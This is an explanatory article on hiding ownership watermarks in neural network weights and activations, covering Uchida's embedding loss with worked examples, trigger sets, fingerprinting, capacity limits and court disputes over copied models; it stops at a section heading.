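# Ownership watermarks hidden in the weights and activation distributions of neural networks

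## What a watermark in the weights is and who can read it

A neural network watermark is a hidden mark that lets a developer show that a network, or a copy of it, is theirs. The idea comes from digital media, where owners have long hidden faint signals in images, audio and video to support copyright claims. Training a capable network takes a great deal of data, computing time and skilled labour, but the result is a file, and anyone who obtains the file has the network. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues were the first to hide an ownership mark in a network's weights, the numbers stored in that file (*Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, 2017). Anyone checking such a mark needs access to the weights.

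### Weights, activations and the training loss

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple fixed function to each sum and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The multipliers in those sums are the weights, which make up nearly all of a network's parameters. Weights stay the same between uses of the network, while activations change with every input. In networks for images, many layers consist of convolution filters, which are small blocks of weights, often three pixels by three, that slide across the picture and compute the same weighted sum at every position. One filter may respond to vertical edges and another to a patch of colour.

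Training sets the weights. It starts from random values and a training loss, a number that grows with the network's mistakes on example data. An algorithm works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Developers often add a second term, a regulariser, which penalises some property of the weights themselves, whatever answers the network gives. A common one adds up the squares of the weights and so keeps them small. A multiplier, λ, sets how much the regulariser counts beside the task:

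total loss = task loss + λ × regulariser

Uchida and colleagues embed their watermark by adding a regulariser, the embedding loss, to the training loss. This term decreases as the bits read from the weights with the owner's key match the watermark more closely.

The weights can hold a watermark because large networks have more weights than their task needs, which leaves "many degrees of freedom in the choice of the exact weights" (Li, Wang and Barni, 2021, *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques*). Many settings of the weights do the task about equally well, so training can find one that also holds the owner's bits. A thief can use the same freedom to look for another good setting without those bits.

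### Two procedures and a key

A watermarking scheme consists of two procedures. The first, Embed, takes a network *W*, a message *b* and a secret key *k*, and produces a marked network *W′*. The second, Extract, takes a suspect network and the key and returns a string of bits:

Embed(*W*, *b*, *k*) → *W′*  Extract(*W′*, *k*) → *b̂*

The message *b* is a string of zeros and ones, and its length is the payload. The bit error rate is the share of positions in which *b̂* differs from *b*. It should be zero for an unaltered marked network and near 50%, the rate expected from random guessing, for an unrelated network.

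The Extract procedure returns a string from any network, marked or not. The evidence is a match between that string and a message the owner fixed beforehand, so the owner also has to show that nobody made up the key and message afterward.

Image watermarking is only a partial model for watermarking weights. An image exists before its owner marks it, so one can measure how much the mark changes it. Li and colleagues note that a network's weights may be created in the same training run that embeds the mark, so there is often no unmarked original to compare. Any damage shows up in the network's accuracy. They also held that an owner could not write the mark directly into finished weights, because the effect on performance would be hard to predict. Later schemes do mark networks after training. *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Learning Models* (Abduljabbar and Younis, 2026) lists several,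 including one that spreads the message over a wide range of the network's weights.

Some watermarks carry a message of many bits, while others can only be detected as present or absent. With *N* bits an owner can choose among 2<sup>*N*</sup> messages, and a detector that may also report "no mark" has 2<sup>*N*</sup> + 1 possible answers. When *N* is zero, only two answers remain, so the yes-or-no kind is called a zero-bit watermark. *TATTOOED* (2022), a scheme for marking weights, gives a yes-or-no answer when checked, although the mark itself holds a longer message such as the owner's signature. Multi-bit marks can identify licensees as well as the owner. A developer who gives each licensee a separately marked copy can tell whose copy was leaked, and ten bits are enough to distinguish 1,024 licensees. Zero-bit marks generally survive changes better, according to Li and colleagues.

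### Marks, triggers and fingerprints

To read a weight watermark, the verifier takes the weights of the layer that carries it and applies the key, without needing to run the network. To read an activation watermark, the verifier feeds the network chosen inputs, records its internal activations, and applies the key to their statistics, such as their averages. *DeepSigns* (2018) introduced a scheme of this second kind. Both kinds require white-box access, meaning access to the weights and internal activations as well as the outputs.

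A trigger-set watermark can be read from a network's outputs alone, so it suits networks that run as online services. The owner trains the network to give planted answers to a secret set of inputs. For example, the network might label photographs of cats as aeroplanes when they have a small stamp in the corner. The verifier later sends those inputs to the suspect service and counts the planted answers. In *DeepTracer* (2025), the verifier declares a network stolen if it gives the planted answer to more than 20% of the inputs, a threshold the researchers chose after trying many marked and unmarked networks. *Protecting Deep Neural Network Intellectual Property with Chaos-Based White-Box Watermarking* (2025) describes trigger-set marks as generally less robust, and vulnerable to an operator who perturbs the outputs or reconstructs the secret inputs. Most of them also show only whether the mark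 is present.

Unlike all of these, a fingerprint uses traits the network already has, so the owner embeds nothing. IPGuard, a 2021 method cited in *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026), uses the classification boundary, the set of inputs at which a network's answer changes from one class to another. Fingerprinting does not reduce the network's accuracy, and an owner can fingerprint a network released years ago without a watermark. However, independently trained networks can share traits too.

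In a dispute in South Korea in January 2026, the head of the company PsionicAI claimed that Solar Open 100B, a language model from the Korean firm Upstage, was derived from a Chinese model, GLM-4.5-Air. His evidence was a similarity of up to 96.8% between the two models' parameters for LayerNorm, a component that rescales activations. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that Upstage disclosed its training records at a public session the next day, and that its chief executive said any models of this standard design would score high on that comparison. The accuser apologised the day after that. A randomly chosen watermark message is much less likely to match by coincidence, because nothing in ordinary training pushes an unrelated network towards the owner's bits.

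### How an ownership case runs

Suppose a company trains a network for photo effects, embeds a 256-bit message, and deposits the key and the message with a notary. Later, a rival releases an app with a very similar effect. The company tries the app and notices that it makes the same odd mistakes as its own product, which is grounds for suspicion but little more. If the rival has published its weights, the company can download them and run Extract right away. Otherwise it has to persuade a court to order access to the weights, and an expert then applies the key and counts how many of the 256 bits match.

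A similar dispute arose in Beijing, though without a watermark. In June 2020 Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, launched an effect that turned users into manga characters in real time. Seven weeks later the company Yiruike launched a similar effect in its app B612. *科技法治典型案例集*, a casebook from the Beijing party committee's office for law-based governance, describes the case. The two apps' drawings resembled each other even in their flaws. Technical experts compared the models and found that their structure, convolution-layer data and activation functions were largely identical. Yiruike answered that an outside contractor had developed its model independently, but could not produce adequate records of the work. The court awarded Douyin 1.5 million yuan in damages and 100,000 yuan in costs, against a claim of more than 5 million.

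The Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld the judgment on 31 March 2025. It protected the model's architecture and parameters under unfair competition law rather than copyright, as National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) explains. According to China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*, the judges concluded that direct use was highly probable because Yiruike likely had access to the model, the structure and parameters matched, and there was no proof of independent development. A watermark that had survived in Yiruike's copy would have given Douyin evidence that depended much less on this missing proof.

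Getting experts access to a defendant's weights is a separate hurdle. American litigants already have a routine for inspecting secret AI material, though the known examples concern training data. The law firm Sterne Kessler describes protocols, modelled on source-code review, under which a few approved people examine the data on a standalone computer in a secure room. Something similar could plausibly work for weights, but a claimant must first get the case to that stage. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed xAI's suit, without leave to amend, because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its confidential information. That suit concerned what former employees might have taken with them, not a marked network, but an owner whose only proof is in the defendant's files faces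 the same problem. A trigger-set watermark or a fingerprint, which the owner can check from outside, may get the case started.

### What owners ask of a watermark

Researchers have drawn up much the same list of requirements since 2017, with some additions.

| Requirement | What it means | What pulls against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The marked network does its task about as well as an unmarked one | Payload, robustness |
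| Reliability | The check finds the mark in networks that carry it | Few false alarms |
| Few false alarms | The check stays negative on networks without the mark | Reliability |
| Robustness | The bits survive changes to the network | Payload, fidelity, covertness |
| Payload | The mark holds many bits | Robustness, fidelity |
| Covertness | Nobody without the key can tell that the network is marked | Robustness, payload |
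| Efficiency | Embedding and reading take little extra computing | Robustness, in some schemes |

Papers define these terms differently. Li and colleagues' survey uses "security" to mean resistance to deliberate attack, while Abduljabbar and Younis use it to mean covertness. "Integrity" usually means few false alarms, but for multi-bit marks Li and colleagues use it to mean a bit error rate of zero.

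A robust watermark should survive both honest and hostile changes to the network. A buyer may fine-tune the network (train it further on new data) or prune it to run on a phone by setting its smallest weights to zero. These changes may have nothing to do with the watermark. A thief may make the same changes to remove the watermark, or may embed a second one in the hope of ruining the first.

Li and colleagues draw fidelity, robustness and payload as the corners of a triangle because improving one tends to worsen the others. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (2025) reports the same three-way conflict in trigger-set marks. The surest way to protect a bit is to spread it over many weights, which leaves less room for other bits. Error-correcting codes also reduce the payload. If a layer has room for 1,000 bits and the owner writes every bit of the message five times,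 a majority vote recovers a bit even when two of its five copies flip, but the message can be only 200 bits long. The owner could instead make the bits more robust by raising λ, but this may reduce accuracy and can leave traces in the statistics of the weights, where someone hunting for a mark would look.

Lowering the match threshold makes detection more reliable but also increases false alarms. An owner who accepts a match of 70% of the bits will detect more damaged copies than one who insists on 95%, but will also wrongly claim more networks that aren't copies. Li and colleagues observe that designers can easily guarantee detection of a yes-or-no mark in an unmodified network, but can never reduce the chance of a false alarm to zero. They have to estimate that chance and make it acceptably small.

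Efficiency seems easy to achieve when reading a weight watermark, which takes little more than a matrix multiplication. Embedding one can take more computation. For example, one of the more robust schemes in Abduljabbar and Younis's comparison has to generate replicas of the network during training.

### When there is only an interface

Many commercial networks never leave their operator's servers. Customers send requests through an interface and get answers back, so an outsider cannot use a weight or activation watermark in these networks.

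In the first situation, the operator runs a stolen copy of the weights. The copy contains the watermark bits, but the owner cannot read them until a court orders access to the weights, someone leaks them, or the operator voluntarily discloses them.

In the second case, the rival never had the weights. It sent the original network many requests and trained its own network to imitate the answers, which is called distillation. The new network's weights come from a separate training run, so the owner's key should not detect a watermark in them, even if a court orders the rival to hand them over. Abduljabbar and Younis list distillation among the weaknesses of a weight watermark that survived the pruning of up to 99% of the weights. Allegations of distillation reached the newest models in October 2026, when IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026)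 covered reports that the two Chinese companies had trained models on outputs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If they did, a watermark in Astra's weights could not prove it.

Owners who fear that someone will train an imitation on their model's outputs watermark those outputs. Shetty (2025), in *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models*, does this for services that turn text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that other software can use. The scheme applies a secret linear transformation to each embedding before sending it to the customer. A network trained on these embeddings also learns the transformation. To test for it, the owner queries the suspected imitation, reverses the transformation and compares the result with the original embeddings.

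## Writing bits into a layer's weights during training

Uchida and colleagues combine the embedding loss with a rule for reading a string of bits from one layer, and many later weight watermarks build on this combination. *LineageMark* (2026), for example, also reads bits from the signs of sums that a secret key defines, but it computes those sums over the weight matrices of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

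### Reading bits from a layer

Uchida and colleagues put the mark in a convolution layer. The layer has *L* filters, each a block of *S* × *S* × *D* weights, where *S* is the filter's width and height in pixels and *D* is the number of channels the layer receives from the one before. The layer they used most has 64 filters of 3 × 3 × 64 weights, or 36,864 weights. Reading the mark takes four steps.

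1. Average the filters. Taking the mean over all 64 filters at each position leaves one block of 3 × 3 × 64 averages.
2. Flatten the block. Writing its numbers in a fixed order gives a list *w* of length *M* = *S* × *S* × *D*, here 576.
3. Multiply by the key. The key matrix *X* has *T* rows, one for each bit of the message, and *M* columns. Row *j* gives the product *z<sub>j</sub>* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *X<sub>ji</sub>* *w<sub>i</sub>*.
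4. Take the sign. Bit *j* is 1 if *z<sub>j</sub>* is zero or more, and 0 if it is negative.

The weights are averaged over the filters because the mean doesn't depend on the filters' order. Anyone can shuffle the filters and rearrange the next layer to match without changing the network's outputs, and a key applied to individual filters would then be matched with the wrong weights.

Training has to move *w* until all *T* signs come out right.

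### The embedding loss and its gradient

With *E*<sub>0</sub> for the task loss and *E*<sub>R</sub> for the embedding loss, the total loss is

*E*(*w*) = *E*<sub>0</sub>(*w*) + λ *E*<sub>R</sub>(*w*)

A sign is no use in a loss, because it jumps at zero and is flat everywhere else, so small changes in the weights usually leave it unchanged. During training Uchida and colleagues therefore replace it with the sigmoid, a smooth curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

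*y<sub>j</sub>* = σ(*z<sub>j</sub>*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z<sub>j</sub>*</sup>)

The value *y<sub>j</sub>* is above 0.5 exactly when the product is positive. The embedding loss compares each *y<sub>j</sub>* with its target bit *b<sub>j</sub>* by cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no classification:

*E*<sub>R</sub>(*w*) = −Σ<sub>*j*</sub> [ *b<sub>j</sub>* log *y<sub>j</sub>* + (1 − *b<sub>j</sub>*) log(1 − *y<sub>j</sub>*) ]

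For a target bit of 1, only the first term is nonzero. The loss is 0.11 when *y<sub>j</sub>* is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 2.30 when it is 0.1.

The gradient, which tells the training algorithm how to move each weight, follows from the chain rule. The cost of one bit changes with *y<sub>j</sub>* at the rate −*b<sub>j</sub>*/*y<sub>j</sub>* + (1 − *b<sub>j</sub>*)/(1 − *y<sub>j</sub>*). The sigmoid changes with *z<sub>j</sub>* at the rate *y<sub>j</sub>*(1 − *y<sub>j</sub>*). Multiplying the two rates leaves just *y<sub>j</sub>* − *b<sub>j</sub>*. Since *z<sub>j</sub>* changes by *X<sub>ji</sub>* for each unit of *w<sub>i</sub>*, the whole gradient is

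∂*E*<sub>R</sub>/∂*w<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> (*y<sub>j</sub>* − *b<sub>j</sub>*) *X<sub>ji</sub>*

Each bit thus pushes *w* along its own row of the key with a force equal to its remaining error. The force is close to 1 for a badly wrong bit and 0.01 for a bit with *y<sub>j</sub>* = 0.99 and target 1. Because the force never reaches zero, training keeps widening the margin by which each bit is read correctly until the task loss, or the usual penalty on large weights, balances the push.

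The owner draws the key matrix *X* before training and keeps it fixed, so training changes *w* but not *X*. The setup resembles a single-layer classifier, except that the multipliers (*X*) are fixed and training adjusts the input (*w*). Fixing the key also matters for the watermark's value as evidence, because anyone who could adjust *X* after training could fit it to almost any network and read whatever message they liked.

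The network file stores the individual filters, not their averages, so the gradient has to pass through the averaging step. Each filter contributes 1/*L* of the average, so each stored weight receives 1/*L* of the gradient for its position. This gradient is the same for all 64 filters, so the embedding loss has no effect on the differences between them. The reading depends only on the 576 averages, so training for the task can still adjust the layer's weights in 36,288 independent ways without changing any product.

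### Two bits by hand

Take a toy layer with only four averages and a message of two bits, both of them 1:

*w* = (0.2, −0.1, 0.3, 0.05)
row 1 of the key = (1, −1, 0.5, 0)
row 2 of the key = (−0.5, 1, −1, 1)

The products are

*z*<sub>1</sub> = 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.45
*z*<sub>2</sub> = −0.1 − 0.1 − 0.3 + 0.05 = −0.45

Bit 1 already reads 1, but bit 2 reads 0 and is wrong. The sigmoid gives *y*<sub>1</sub> ≈ 0.611 and *y*<sub>2</sub> ≈ 0.389, and subtracting the target of 1 from each leaves errors of −0.389 and −0.611. The gradient is the sum of the two rows, each multiplied by its error:

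−0.389 × (1, −1, 0.5, 0) − 0.611 × (−0.5, 1, −1, 1) ≈ (−0.084, −0.221, 0.416, −0.611)

Now take one step of size 0.5 on the embedding loss alone, ignoring the task and treating the averages as if they were stored weights. Subtracting half the gradient gives

new *w* ≈ (0.242, 0.011, 0.092, 0.355)

| | Target | Product before | Reads | Product after | Reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.28 | 1 |
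| Bit 2 | 1 | −0.45 | 0 | 0.15 | 1 |

Both bits now read 1, and the embedding loss has fallen from about 1.44 to 1.18. The key has not changed.

The product for bit 1 went down, although its own push was upwards. The two rows point in partly opposite directions (their entry-by-entry products add up to −2), so the stronger push for bit 2 outweighed the push for bit 1. Long random rows interfere much less. If a row has 576 entries drawn from a standard normal distribution, its product with itself is about 576, while its product with another such row is typically around 24 in size, or 4% as large. Li and colleagues use this near-independence to explain how all the bits can share the same weights. They class the method as spread spectrum, an older watermarking technique that spreads each bit thinly over many carriers. With 256 rows the small overlaps add up, but training adjusts all the bits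 together and can correct for them.

### One weight, two weights or all of them

The formula works with any key matrix, and Uchida and colleagues compared three designs. In the direct design, each row of *X* contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros, so each bit gives the sign of one averaged weight. In the difference design, each row has one 1, one −1 and otherwise zeros, so each bit shows which of two averaged weights is larger. The random design fills the matrix with independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so every bit depends on every averaged weight.

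They tested the designs on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The network was a wide residual network, in which blocks of layers add their results to their inputs and each layer has more filters than in the standard version. They trained it from scratch for 200 passes through the data with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic training algorithm, and set λ to 0.01. The message had 256 bits. These are their results from 2017:

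| Key design | Test error | Embedding loss | Effect on the layer's weight histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 8.04% | – | – |
| Direct | 8.21% | 0.124 | Many large weights, with a peak near 2 |
| Difference | 8.37% | 0.062 | Most weights pushed away from zero in both directions |
| Random | 7.97% | 0.000476 | No significant change |

All three key designs returned the full message without error, and Uchida and colleagues chose the random one for the rest of their experiments. The embedding loss was 130 times lower for the random key than for the difference key. The test errors alone would not justify the choice, because the worst design misclassified only 33 more of the 10,000 test images than the unmarked network did, and an error rate of 8% measured on that many images is uncertain by about 0.3 percentage points.

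The losses in the table appear to be averages per bit, because an unmarked network scored 1.066 and a sum over 256 bits would be well over 100. An average loss of 0.124 corresponds to *y<sub>j</sub>* ≈ 0.88 and a product of about 2. In the direct design, the product is one averaged weight, so that average has to be about 2, which is where the peak appeared. Trained weights are normally far smaller, and the penalty on large weights constantly shrinks them.

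The random design reached a much larger product, around 7.6, with smaller changes. One bit requires a typical contribution of only 0.013 from each of the 576 averages. The changes for 256 bits partly cancel and add up to roughly 0.2 per average, about a tenth of the change required by the direct design for a weaker result.

The test message was all ones. This makes no difference to the random design, because its rows are as likely to point in one direction as in the opposite one. In the direct design, it made all the enlarged weights positive, whereas a mixed message would presumably have produced two peaks, near 2 and −2. Anyone who plotted the weights could notice either pattern.

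The random design is easier to detect than the 2017 histograms suggested. *RIGA* (2019), which proposes a more covert scheme, cites a demonstration that the embedding term changes the distribution of the layer's weights enough to reveal the mark to others.

A later variant starts from a random matrix and makes its rows exactly perpendicular, which removes the interference seen in the two-bit example. In *Adam and the Ants*, Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González (2020) tried it on FFDNet, a network that removes noise from photographs, embedding 256 bits by fine-tuning with SGD. Random rows lowered image quality by about 0.45 decibels, from 32.13 to 31.66 on one test set, while perpendicular rows lowered it by 0.1. The difference may not be due to the rows alone, because the runs with perpendicular rows also used a λ of 20 instead of 5 and needed 98,510 training steps instead of 42,780.

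### How much accuracy the mark costs

With the random key, the marked network's test error was 7.97%, against 8.04% for the unmarked one. Li and colleagues mention that an embedding term can reduce overfitting, the tendency of a network to memorise its training examples, but this difference of seven images in 10,000 is too small to suggest that the watermark improved the network. It is safer to conclude that embedding 256 bits did not measurably reduce this network's accuracy.

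Later experiments mostly gave similar results. In *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, Yao, Song and Jin (2025) re-ran the method with 256 bits and λ = 1 as a baseline for their own scheme. They trained two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-18, on five data sets each. The marked network was more accurate than the unmarked one in six of these ten comparisons and less accurate in the other four, with a largest gap of 0.62 percentage points. They recovered every message in full. Embedding lengthened each pass through the training data from 23.6 to 24.3 seconds, or about 3%.

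*SoK* (2021), which compared eleven watermarking schemes including this one, found a less favourable result. Marking a network typically lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point, both on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million larger photographs. On CIFAR-10, embedding a weight watermark took about 9% of the time needed to train a network from scratch. The comparison mainly tested resistance to removal, and stronger embedding settings may account for some of the extra accuracy loss. A loss near zero is therefore possible, but an owner who wants a watermark that is harder to remove shouldn't count on it.

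### Embedding during training, fine-tuning or distillation

An owner doesn't have to plan the watermark before training begins. Uchida and colleagues tested three moments for adding the embedding loss.

The embedding described so far happens while training from scratch. An owner can also embed the watermark by fine-tuning a finished network with the extra term, which is useful for marking each licensee's copy separately.

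Embedding by distillation also starts from a trained network, unlike a rival's imitation, which is trained from scratch. It needs no labelled data because the network's own answers, recorded before embedding, serve as the labels. Uchida and colleagues intended it for a third party, such as a platform that distributes models, that marks a network on the owner's behalf without having the owner's labels.

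The table compares marked networks, each carrying 256 bits, with unmarked ones that went through the same training. Caltech-101 is a smaller collection of pictures of objects in 101 categories.

| Moment of embedding | Test error, unmarked | Test error, marked | Embedding loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch on CIFAR-10 | 8.04% | 7.97% | 0.00048 |
| Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 after training on CIFAR-10 | 7.66% | 7.70% | 0.00049 |
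| Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 after training on Caltech-101 | 7.93% | 7.94% | 0.00048 |
| Distillation on CIFAR-10 | 7.86% | 7.75% | 0.00050 |

The largest gap between a marked network and its unmarked counterpart is 0.11 percentage points, and the embedding loss is almost the same in every row. But the fine-tuning was heavy. In the CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10 run, Uchida and colleagues raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, from the 0.0008 it had reached by the end of the first training back to its initial value of 0.1. This in effect trained the network a second time, so it is hard to tell from these results whether a brief, gentle round of fine-tuning would be enough to embed the watermark.

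Other schemes write the bits before or after training. In *Robust DNN Watermarking via Fixed Embedding Weights with Optimized Distribution*, Tondi, Costanzo and Barni (2022) set the marked weights before training, at positions that depend on a secret key, and freeze them while the rest of the network trains. Editing trained weights without the task loss failed in the 2017 tests, but *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) describes computing a watermark for one layer of a trained language model in a tenth of a second.

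### Choosing the layer, λ, the optimiser and the moment

A watermark disappears if a later user discards the layer that carries it. People who adapt a network to a new task often replace its last, fully connected layers, so Uchida and colleagues used convolutional layers. In *Digital Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), an extended version of the 2017 work, Nagai, Uchida and colleagues favour a layer near the input, where they expect fine-tuning to alter the weights less and where a new task is less likely to require a different layout. They also advise keeping the choice of layer secret along with the key, since someone who knows the layer can target it with a second watermark.

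The drawback of early layers is that they have fewer weights to hold a message. In the CIFAR-10 network, the three candidate layers had 576, 1,152 and 2,304 averaged weights, in order from the input. A 256-bit message fits in any of them, but a 2,048-bit message had errors when read from the smallest.

If the multiplier λ is too small, the task loss dominates and some bits are still wrong when training ends. If it is too large, accuracy can fall and the layer can become conspicuous. A correct reading does not prove that λ was large enough. A bit with *y<sub>j</sub>* = 0.51 reads as 1, but a slight change to the weights can flip it, so the implementer also needs to check how far each *y<sub>j</sub>* is from 0.5.

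Values of λ do not carry over well from one project to another. Uchida and colleagues used 0.01, Yao and colleagues used 1, and Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González used values from 0.05 to 20. Part of the spread may come from whether the losses of the bits are summed or averaged. The 2017 formula sums them, so with 256 bits, someone who copies λ = 0.01 into code that averages them gets a watermark term 256 times weaker than intended and would need λ = 2.56 to match it. The number of filters also matters, because averaging the weights across *L* filters divides the watermark gradient on each stored weight by *L*.

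Many developers train with Adam instead of plain SGD. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so when the embedding loss dominates, weights with strong and weak gradients move almost equally far, some up and some down. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González found that this produces two spikes in the histogram of weight changes, one on each side of zero, at every λ they tried. At larger values of λ, the spikes also reshaped the histogram of the weights themselves, the only one of the two that an outsider can see. SGD left no such spikes. Adam kept the network's image quality almost unchanged, so an implementer who looks only at performance would choose Adam and expose the watermark.

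Embedding a watermark while training a network from scratch adds little work, but every copy of the network then carries the same message. Fine-tuning allows a different message for each copy but requires another round of training each time. With a very small learning rate of 0.000001, chosen for fine-tuning, Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González needed between 27,110 and 98,510 steps of ordinary SGD or Adam before all 256 bits read correctly.

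Distillation reduces accuracy when the images differ too much from those on which the network was trained. When Nagai and colleagues used a CIFAR-10 network's outputs on Caltech-101 images to embed a watermark, the error on CIFAR-10 rose from 8.04% to 28.34%. They did not report results for an unmarked network distilled on the same images, so how much the watermark contributed is unknown. The mismatched images are the likelier cause, because the watermark had little effect on accuracy when the images matched. A platform that marks networks for others therefore needs suitable images, though it doesn't need labels.

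The public code for the 2017 method, *dnn-watermark* by yu4u, saves the key matrix in a separate file, and the extraction script needs both that file and the network's weights. An owner who loses the key file can no longer read the message, even from an untouched copy of the network. The code also depends on old versions of Keras and TensorFlow, two programming libraries for neural networks. According to its instructions, custom regularisers, which it uses to add the embedding loss, may not work in later versions of Keras.

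## How many bits fit, and which code to use

Uchida and colleagues put 256 bits into 576 averaged weights without measurably reducing their network's accuracy. They attribute this to the network's surplus of weights (overparameterisation). Their explanation depends on three premises: that many settings of the weights do the task about equally well, that a message under a random key requires only a modest change to the weights, and that training can find a setting that both does the task and carries the message. These premises hold well for 256 bits in that layer, for a thief as well as for the owner, but they weaken as the message gets longer.

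### Spare weights

Uchida and colleagues support the claim that many weight settings work equally well by citing theoretical studies of how the training loss varies with the weights. According to these studies, a deep network has many local minima (settings that no small change improves), and almost all of them probably have an error close to the lowest possible. The embedding loss then only needs to guide training to a good minimum that also holds the message.

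Pruning gives more direct evidence that networks have spare room for a watermark. In *DeepMarks*, Chen, Rohani and Koushanfar (2018) pruned a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy fell only at pruning rates above 90%. But the effect on accuracy depends on which weights are removed. In *Spread-Transform Dither Modulation Watermarking of Deep Neural Network*, Li, Tondi and Barni (2020) set random weights to zero in a single layer of a similar network. The test error rose from 8.45% to 8.99% with 30% of that layer's weights removed, to 10.86% with 50% and to 21.15% with 70%.

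### How far the weights have to move

The smallest change that makes a message readable is easy to estimate. Here the list *w* has *M* = 576 averaged weights and the message has *T* = 256 bits. The entries of the key matrix have a standard deviation of 1, so each row's product with *w* has a random sign and is typically about as large as the length of *w* (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). About half the bits, 128, therefore read correctly before any embedding. For each of the others, the product is on the wrong side of zero, and moving *w* along that bit's row of the key can bring it to the correct side.

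A row of 576 random entries has a length of about 24, so each correction moves *w* by about 1/24 of its own length. The rows are nearly perpendicular, so the 128 corrections combine by Pythagoras' theorem:

least shift / length of *w* ≈ √128 / 24 ≈ 0.47

For other sizes the estimate is √(*T*/2*M*).

A 47% shift in *w* can mean a much smaller change to each filter, because *w* consists of averages across filters. If the layer's 64 filters were independent and centred on zero, averaging would cancel most of their weights, and *w* would be only an eighth as long as a typical filter. Adding the same shift to every filter would then change each one by about 6% of its length. Real filters are not independent, so this figure is only an illustration.

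It also describes the weakest readable mark, where the corrected products are barely past zero. The 2017 network had products of around 7.6, which requires *w* to have a length of at least 5. The unmarked network's *w* probably had a length of about 2, judging by its embedding loss of 1.066 per bit. "Modest" therefore fits the smallest change that makes the bits readable, but not the larger change needed for a comfortable margin.

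### The limit near two bits per weight

Each bit restricts *w* to a half-space, which is the region on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. For a message of *T* bits, the *M* numbers in *w* must satisfy *T* such conditions at once.

With two numbers, the boundaries are lines through the origin of a plane. Two lines cut the plane into four sectors, one for each two-bit message. Three lines make only six sectors, so two of the eight three-bit messages have no solution. Four lines make eight sectors, so half of the sixteen four-bit messages have no solution.

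In *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities with Applications in Pattern Recognition* (1965), the information theorist Thomas Cover gave the count for any size. If the boundaries lie in general position, as random ones do, the number of messages with a solution is

2 × Σ<sub>*k*=0</sub><sup>*M*−1</sup> C(*T* − 1, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. Every message has a solution as long as *T* is no larger than *M*. At *T* = 2*M* exactly half of them do, and for large *M* the change around that point is abrupt. With 576 numbers, practically every 1,024-bit message has a solution, but only about 8% of 1,200-bit messages do.

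Uchida and colleagues advise keeping *T* below *M*, half of Cover's limit. They trained networks with four message lengths in three layers. Each cell gives the test error, then the embedding loss per bit:

| Bits | 576 averaged weights | 1,152 averaged weights | 2,304 averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 7.97%, 0.0005 | 7.98%, 0.0007 | 7.92%, 0.011 |
| 512 | 8.47%, 0.0008 | 8.22%, 0.0008 | 7.84%, 0.013 |
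| 1,024 | 8.43%, 0.067 | 8.12%, 0.0015 | 7.84%, 0.015 |
| 2,048 | 8.17%, 0.535 | 8.93%, 0.037 | 7.75%, 0.031 |

The embedding loss jumps when the message becomes longer than the list of averages. It rises 83-fold between 512 and 1,024 bits in the smallest layer, and 24-fold between 1,024 and 2,048 bits in the middle one. The test error doesn't follow this pattern, and was only 8.17% for the worst-fitting message, 2,048 bits in 576 averages. An overlong message therefore mainly damages the watermark rather than the network's accuracy. The largest layer has a fairly high loss even when the message is shorter than the list of averages, probably because it has 256 filters instead of 64, so each stored weight receives a quarter of the gradient from the embedding loss.

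A wrong bit adds at least 0.69 to the summed loss, so with an average loss of 0.067 per bit, up to 10% of the bits could be wrong. The table alone therefore cannot show whether messages between *M* and 2*M* bits can be read. Li, Tondi and Barni measured the bit error rate on both sides of Cover's limit of 2*M* bits, using the same three layer sizes, and found that errors appear where his formula predicts. At 1.78 bits per averaged weight (1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 bits), every message was read without error. At 2.08 bits per averaged weight (1,200, 2,400 and 4,800 bits), 15.67%, 12.46% and 11.88% of the bits were wrong, respectively.

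Training does not always reach the limit. The same method left about 13% of the bits wrong in two other networks, at 1.74 and 1.78 bits per averaged weight, even though a solution almost certainly existed. Above the limit, training also left more errors than necessary. If an owner ignored 100 of the 1,200 bits in the smallest layer, the other 1,100 would very probably have a solution and about half of the 100 would be right by chance, leaving about 4% of the bits wrong instead of 15.67%.

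Even where training succeeds, a payload well below the limit makes the watermark more robust. As conditions accumulate, the region that satisfies all of them narrows, and *w* ends up close to some of its boundaries. Elizabeth Gardner's *The Space of Interactions in Neural Network Models* (1988) gives a formula for how close. For 576 averaged weights, the largest margin that all bits can have at once is, by this formula, 1.14 times the length of *w* for 256 bits, 0.56 times for 512 and 0.075 times for 1,024.

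### Training has to find the setting

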